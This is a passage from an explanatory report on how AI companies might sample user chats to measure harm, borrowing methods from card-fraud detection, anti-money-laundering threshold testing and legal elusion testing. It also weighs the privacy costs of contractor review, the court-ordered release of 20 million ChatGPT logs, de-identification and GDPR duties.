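| Investigated cards only | 32 | 32 | 0.87 |
| Both kinds in one training set | 22 | 25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 21 | 25 | 0.94 |
| Correct labels for all recent payments | 25 | 30 | 0.96 |

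The researchers found 12 more fraudulent cards a day in the later data when they kept the labels apart than when they mixed them, with the same number of phone calls. The yield varied widely from day to day, but the differences between methods were statistically significant. The researchers also joined nonconsecutive months to create a sudden shift in the data. The averaged classifiers' yield then fell by 7.7%, compared with 12.5% for the classifier trained only on delayed labels.

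The classifier trained only on investigated cards was good at picking the top 100 but the worst at ranking everything else. No card company could build the ideal classifier in the last row, because it would need the correct label for every payment at once, yet it still found fewer fraudulent cards than the averaged classifiers. Labels from suspicious cases help a classifier tell other suspicious cases apart, but it needs labels from ordinary payments to rank those payments. An AI company could follow the same approach by training one chat classifier on reviewers' decisions about flagged chats and another on randomly drawn chats.

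The researchers also tried to correct feedback bias with weights, as survey statisticians do, but in the later data this lowered the yield of the classifier trained on investigated cards from 32 to 26. They think the weights reduced the influence of the payments most likely to be fraudulent. Weights also can't correct for the cards outside the top 100, which had no chance of being checked.

Random checks would solve this, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because each such check would leave a riskier payment unchecked. If a company replaced the ten lowest-ranked of its 100 daily checks with checks of random payments, it would miss fewer than four fraudulent cards a day, assuming the lowest-ranked alerts are no more likely than average to be fraud. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, the random checks would find one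 fraud about every 50 days. A card company can reasonably decide against random checks, since customers will eventually report many of the frauds it missed.

### Old evidence and automatic decisions

Random checks are more useful when a company wants software to make decisions alone. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes letting software approve or block payments in a given score range only if random checks show that its error rate there is low enough. Analysts decide all other cases.

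Deng proves that past checks alone can't guarantee that today's decisions are safe, however many there are, because fraud may have changed since. The company has to assume a limit on how fast the error rate can rise. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 1%, assumes a rise of at most 0.01 percentage points a day, and has checks that are 30 days old on average. The checks must then support a rate of 0.7%, which takes about 430 clean results instead of 300. (Deng's standard is stricter, because it has to hold for many thresholds and dates at once.)

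Deng tested the method with simulated checks on three public datasets about financial crime, assuming that risk did not change over time. The middle two columns below come from subtraction.

| Dataset | Decisions automated | Decided by analysts | Automated but also checked | Total human workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 15.6% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67.4% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 46.0% |
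| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 18.7% | 24.4% | 43.1% |

In the third dataset, people spent more time checking the software than deciding cases themselves. If they do too few checks, the company has to wait longer before it can automate anything, but too many checks take up the time that automation was supposed to save.

A company that lets a classifier clear chats unread is automating a decision of this kind. It couldn't check a tenth or more of the cleared chats, as was done in these tests, but the number of checks it needs depends mainly on the error rate it will accept, not on its traffic. If it accepts at most one harmful chat in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 recent reviews, none of which found harm.

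### Testing just below the threshold

Banks have a cheaper way to check the limits they use to detect money laundering. Their software flags transactions or accounts that exceed these limits, and in below-threshold testing, investigators also examine a sample that fell just short. *Optimizing your AML program with above-the-line/below-the-line testing* (Luttrell, 2023) recommends testing on both sides of a limit to find the right setting.

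Suppose a bank flags accounts that receive more than $50,000 in transfers in a month and tests accounts that receive between $40,000 and $50,000.

| | Above $50,000 | $40,000 to $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 400 | 2,000 |
| Accounts reviewed | 400 | 200 |
| Suspicious accounts found | 40 | 4 |
| Estimated suspicious accounts | 40 | 40 |
| Reviews per suspicious account | 10 | 50 |

The bank appears to be missing as many suspicious accounts just below the limit as it catches above it. With only four cases in the sample, the number missed could be from about 11 to 100. Lowering the limit to $40,000 would catch them but give investigators six times as many accounts to review.

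A bank with too few investigators may be tempted to leave the limit unchanged. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), US examiners test transactions on both sides of the limit, and regulators have taken action against institutions that let staff numbers determine the test results. AI companies have no comparable examiners, so an outsider can't tell whether a company chose a chat threshold based on risk or on the size of its review team.

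The area just below a threshold is worth checking because people who know the limit try to stay under it. Money launderers split a large deposit into several small ones, and chatbot users reword a request until it gets through. But the test covers only a narrow band, which in the example excludes accounts that receive $5,000 a month. Similarly, a test of chats scoring slightly below the threshold can't find coded language that a classifier scores near zero.

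### Testing the discard pile

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over all its relevant documents, and lawyers use software to help find them among perhaps a million files. To check for relevant documents they missed, lawyers use the elusion test, in which they read a random sample of all the documents they plan neither to hand over nor to review. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, says lawyers are using the test alongside older checks or even in place of them, partly because the older checks require very large samples when relevant documents are rare.

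Suppose a firm has a million documents. Its lawyers review the 100,000 that the software ranks highest and mark 18,000 as relevant. They then read 1,500 of the 900,000 discarded documents and find 6 relevant ones.

$$\text{elusion rate} = \frac{6}{1{,}500} = 0.4\% \qquad \text{missed} \approx 0.4\% \times 900{,}000 = 3{,}600$$

$$\text{coverage} \approx \frac{18{,}000}{18{,}000 + 3{,}600} = 83\%$$

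Because the estimate depends on six documents, coverage could be anywhere from about 70% to 93%.

Even an elusion rate as low as 0.4% means little without the number of relevant documents found. If the lawyers had found only 1,000, the same rate would put coverage at 22%. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide to widely used review software, therefore recommends a version of the test that draws its sample from all the documents and also estimates coverage. An AI company could mislead readers in the same way if it reported only the small share of harmful chats among those it didn't flag.

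ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* explains that the test can also overstate coverage, because the discard pile doesn't include documents that lawyers read and wrongly rejected. If they wrongly rejected 2% of the 82,000 documents they marked irrelevant, they missed another 1,640, and coverage falls from 83% to 77%. ACEDS recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected. For chats, this means rereading some dismissed cases as well, since a test of unflagged accounts would miss a decision like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case.

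Harmful chats are also much rarer than relevant documents are in most lawsuits. In the invented example of a million conversations, a sample of 1,500 from the low stratum would have only about a 21% chance of including at least one harmful chat.

### Where chats differ from money

An auditor knows the size of a balance before opening the record, and the balance can't be overstated by more than that amount. Reviewers have no such figure for a chat, since neither its risk score nor its length measures how much damage it could do. Auditors also consider more than the amount, and GAO tells them that a small error can matter if, for example, it involves fraud or a conflict of interest.

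Setting a tolerable amount is also harder. A company can decide how many insulting replies a month it will accept before it changes its model, but few would publish a tolerable number of missed attack plans. Without a tolerable number, a company can't calculate a sample size the way auditors do, but it can still choose how precise its estimate should be.

Card fraud detection differs most from chat review in how people find out which cases are real. A fraud investigator can phone the cardholder, who is usually the victim and wants to help, but a chat reviewer who suspects that someone is planning violence can't settle the matter by asking that person. Frauds that investigators miss may still come to light when the cardholder reads a statement and asks the bank for a refund. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) notes that this takes time, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection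 Pipeline and related issues* (2022) adds that some customers rarely check their statements, so even fraud labels contain errors.

Most harmful chats never get a late label, because nobody reports them. In the earlier example of user reports, 980 of 1,000 harmful chats drew no complaint. If an AI company copied the card issuers and counted every chat without a complaint as harmless, it would train its classifier to ignore nearly all the harm it was missing. Relatives, the police or the press confirm some cases, but mostly after something terrible has happened.

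Card companies can therefore skip random checks more safely than AI companies can, because their customers label the unselected payments without taking up investigators' time. An AI company can get labels for its unselected chats only by having someone read them.

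## The privacy cost: contractors and a court order for 20 million chats

Users lose some privacy whenever a reviewer opens their chats, even if the reviewer finds no harm. Two recent events show how ordinary users' chats can reach people they never expected to read them. OpenAI gave hundreds of contractors real conversations so they could rate ChatGPT's replies, and a US court ordered the company to hand 20 million conversations to news publishers that were suing it.

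### Project Lily

OpenAI codenamed the contractors' work Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology site 404 Media, reported that the contractors read a large stream of users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and criticised the chatbot's replies. The main purpose was to improve the model, but this overlapped with safety, since internal documents showed contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. Most of the people whose chats they read were probably under no suspicion, because the contractors were judging the chatbot rather than looking for dangerous users.

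The contractors didn't see usernames, and OpenAI first ran the text through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. The company acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI warns on the filter's page that the tool can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Contractors could also see a summary of the user's "memories", the facts ChatGPT keeps about a person from earlier chats. The summary sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for and where they might live, so hiding the username protected them less.

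One person who works with the prompts told Cox that they didn't think users knew people were reading their chats. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that this may happen. The company didn't answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. OpenAI's help pages disclose the practice, but most people never look for them. Google's Gemini includes a notice that humans review some saved chats.

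404 Media had also seen real prompts, so OpenAI's controls had not kept every chat within the review teams.

### How the publishers got a sample

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers later joined. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their text to users. OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage, and it told the court it would have to decompress billions of them before it could search them, so the two sides agreed to use a sample.

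In its objection to the court's orders, OpenAI (2025) says the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. In August 2025 they chose nearly all of these from a list of metadata that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. Both accounts can be true if the publishers picked at random from the list. Since OpenAI held tens of billions of logs, an eligible chat had at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected.

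The dispute began that October, when the publishers asked for the whole sample and OpenAI offered only the relevant part. It proposed to find this part using search terms and a program that looks for runs of words shared with the publishers' articles. For all other chats, OpenAI would use classifiers to report what people had used ChatGPT for, without showing the text to anyone outside the company.

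OpenAI argued that between 99.994% and 99.999% of the chats had no specific relevance to the case. It took these figures from prevalence rates in the publishers' request for the larger sample. If these figures are right, the 20 million chats include 200 to 1,200 relevant ones, and the publishers would receive 17,000 to 100,000 other chats for each relevant one.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. She found that chats containing copied text were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence, which relies partly on how much people use ChatGPT for unrelated things. There is also a statistical argument for her ruling, because if the publishers received only the chats that a search found, they couldn't check what it missed, just as lawyers can't run an elusion test without the discarded documents.

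Wang relied on three privacy safeguards, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026): the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the publishers could use the chats. OpenAI replied that a protective order doesn't undo the initial disclosure and that a smaller sample doesn't help the people still in it. It also pointed out that the court had let the Times withhold its own chat logs, which contained the same kind of private material.

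District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. He wrote that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

OpenAI told the court that a chat about someone's finances or immigration status is still private after the names are removed. That argument isn't wrong just because OpenAI had an interest in keeping evidence from its opponents, and it also applies to the chats OpenAI gave to its contractors.

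### Where the case stands

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang counted about 15.4 million logs, or over 1,200 redactions per log. She called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work with fewer redactions (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). OpenAI delivered a less redacted version a week later.

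In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. Her order, quoted by the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), required the two sides to first agree on how to remove identifying details. These logs predate a filter that OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

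In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company deleted billions of chats and misled the court about its ability to search them. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle some or all of the claims without a trial.

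In Project Lily, people read the chats, but the publishers' lawyers and consultants will probably read very few of the 20 million. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 670,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 300 people. The lawyers and consultants will mostly run searches, so for most users the harm is the risk of a leak or misuse.

### Harmless chats read per harmful one

Neither event was a search for dangerous users. When a company does review chats for safety, the yield $y$ determines how many harmless chats people read for each harmful one they find:

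$$\text{harmless chats per harmful one} = \frac{1-y}{y}$$

Reviewers read 999 harmless chats for each harmful one at a yield of 0.1%, and about 7 at a yield of 12%. The table applies these yields to the hypothetical million conversations, with a budget of 1,000 reviews.

| Allocation (high/middle/low) | Harmless chats read | Per harmful one | Chance of review, high score | Chance of review, low score |
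|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 999 | 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Neyman (96/198/706) | 987 | 78 | 1.9% | 0.07% |
| Mostly high (700/200/100) | 915 | 11 | 14% | 0.01% |
| High stratum only | 880 | 7 | 20% | 0% |

The ratio falls by a factor of more than a hundred from the first row to the last, but the number of harmless chats read falls by only 12%. If reviewers read a fixed number of chats, a better classifier mainly helps them find more harmful ones. It spares many people from having their chats read only if the company stops once reviewers have found enough harmful chats. To find 120 harmful chats, reviewers would have to read about 120,000 chats at random, compared with 1,000 from the high stratum.

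Score-based review also concentrates the intrusion on a small share of harmless chats. The high stratum contains 4,400 of them, or 0.44% of all harmless chats, and under the last allocation reviewers read no harmless chats from outside it. Many will be about suicidal thoughts, past abuse, sex or violent fiction, because such subjects raise the score. A random sample contains mostly homework, recipes and work emails, whose authors would mind less, although the company has no particular reason to read those chats.

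Suppose a stranger reading a harmless high-scoring chat is ten times as bad for the user as a stranger reading an average chat. The 880 harmless chats from the high stratum then count as 8,800, about nine times the total intrusion of the random sample. The intrusion per harmful chat found is still lower, at 73 compared with 999. Random review would do less damage per harmful chat found only if high-scoring chats were more than about 136 times as sensitive as average ones. A company can therefore defend score-based review as a way to find harmful chats, but it should treat the people it reads about with more care than their small number suggests.

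### What removing names leaves behind

De-identification means removing details that show who wrote a text, such as names, phone numbers and account numbers. It can fail because the filter misses some of them. If a filter catches a share $q$ of identifying details, its errors are independent and a chat contains $k$ such details, the chance that at least one remains is

$$1 - q^k$$

A filter that catches 98% of personal details would miss at least one in 18% of chats with ten details and in 64% of chats with fifty, so long, personal conversations get the least protection.

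A combination of ordinary facts can also identify someone. Suppose a user lives in a town of 50,000 people, has a job shared by one resident in 200, and has an illness that affects one in 250. If job and illness are unrelated, only one resident is likely to fit. In its court filing, OpenAI gave the example of AOL, which in 2006 published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

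Removing more text makes a chat less useful, as the 19 billion redactions showed. In a safety review, it could also hide the danger. If a filter blanks out the person, school and date named in a threat, a reviewer might dismiss the threat as vague. A company could instead replace such details with labels like "a named classmate" and let a senior reviewer restore the original text in serious cases. It also has to be able to trace the chat to an account if it wants to ban the user or refer them to the police.

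### Other safeguards

Showing reviewers only excerpts limits how much of each chat they see, but it may remove the context that shows an apparent threat is a line from a novel. Access logs, which record who opened which chat, help a company catch staff who browse out of curiosity. They can't stop a reviewer from recognising a neighbour or photographing the screen.

When automated systems read chats first, people don't see most of them. In November 2025 OpenAI said it planned to build fully automated systems to detect safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks might then reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". Ten months later, hundreds of contractors were rating replies for quality, which the plan didn't rule out because it was about safety.

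OpenAI also plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even the company can't read them. This would protect users from contractors, courts and hackers. But then the company could no longer measure what its automated systems miss. It could ask volunteers to share chats, but people with something to hide would rarely agree.

Short retention limits how much a company can leak or a court can demand, but courts can override it. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the company said it later won back users' ability to delete them. Deletion also removes evidence a safety team may need, for example to reread cases it dismissed. A compromise is to delete the text on schedule and keep the reviewer's verdict, the score and the inclusion probability. These are enough to recalculate a past prevalence estimate but not to correct a wrong verdict.

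### The holes that opt-outs leave

The court's sample left out temporary chats, deleted chats and chats from Enterprise customers, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes. OpenAI says the sample also excludes its education and smaller business plans and the programming interface that developers use. The 20 million chats therefore represent stored consumer chats, not all use of OpenAI's models.

According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced over a million of the chats the publishers had picked, about 5% of the sample, because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They say the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web, which are the chats most likely to draw on current news articles. Replacing missing chats keeps the sample the same size but makes it less accurate if the replacements differ from the chats that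 were lost.

The same applies to harm. If a share $e$ of chats can't be sampled, the true rate is

$$\theta = (1-e)\,\theta_{\text{in}} + e\,\theta_{\text{out}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{in}}$ is the rate among chats that the company can sample and $\theta_{\text{out}}$ the rate among the others. Suppose 10% of chats are out of reach, and harm is five times as common there as the 0.1% that reviewers measure elsewhere. The true rate is then 0.14%, so the estimate misses more than a quarter of the harm. More reviews of the other 90% would not reveal this.

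Some business contracts require zero retention, meaning the company doesn't store the text after answering. Classifiers can still check these conversations as they happen, and the company can count the flags, but it can't later read a sample to see how many flags were right. The company could ask these business customers to review a random sample themselves and report the totals.

Companies can reduce the gaps in their samples by letting users decide separately about model training and safety review, which users often see as a single choice. Someone who doesn't want their chats to train a model may not object to a very small chance that a reviewer will read one to measure harm. But if a company has promised these users that nobody will read their chats for any purpose, it has to leave those chats out and state how much traffic its estimate omits.

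### Purpose, necessity and notice

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and bars them from reusing it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Sampling chats to investigate abuse and sampling them to improve the style of replies are different purposes, so a notice about the first doesn't cover the second.

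The same article limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. This favours stratified sampling, since in the invented example Neyman allocation matches the accuracy of a uniform sample while people read 2,500 fewer chats. The limit also means that a company should decide how precise an estimate it needs before it draws the sample. Chats about health, religion or sex life need a further justification under Article 9, and both random and score-based samples will include some.

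When the company collects people's data, Article 13 requires it to tell them what it will use the data for and who will receive it, at least by category. This duty still applies if the company removes names before passing chats on. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an EU agency had sent people's comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. As Constantin explains, the court held that the duty to inform applies before any transfer and depends on what the collecting organisation knows, not on whether the recipient can identify anyone. The court was applying a parallel law for EU bodies, but that law's wording on notice is almost the same as the GDPR's. If the GDPR applies in the same way, the company had to inform people whether or not a Project Lily contractor could have worked out who wrote a prompt.

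Company policies differ most in whose chats people may read to improve the product.

| Company | Chats open to this kind of review | What the company removes first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Those of users who have not opted out | Usernames and details its filter recognises |
| Anthropic | Those of users who switch the setting on | Account identifiers |
| Google | Some saved chats, unless Keep Activity is off | The link to the user's account |

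Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what personal information its contractors see, but that contractors working on personalisation may see some of it. Safety review is harder for users to avoid because the opt-outs at Google and OpenAI don't cover it.

Companies also keep chats for very different periods. In August 2025 Anthropic extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who let it train on their chats. Under its privacy notice that year, Google could keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user had since deleted them.
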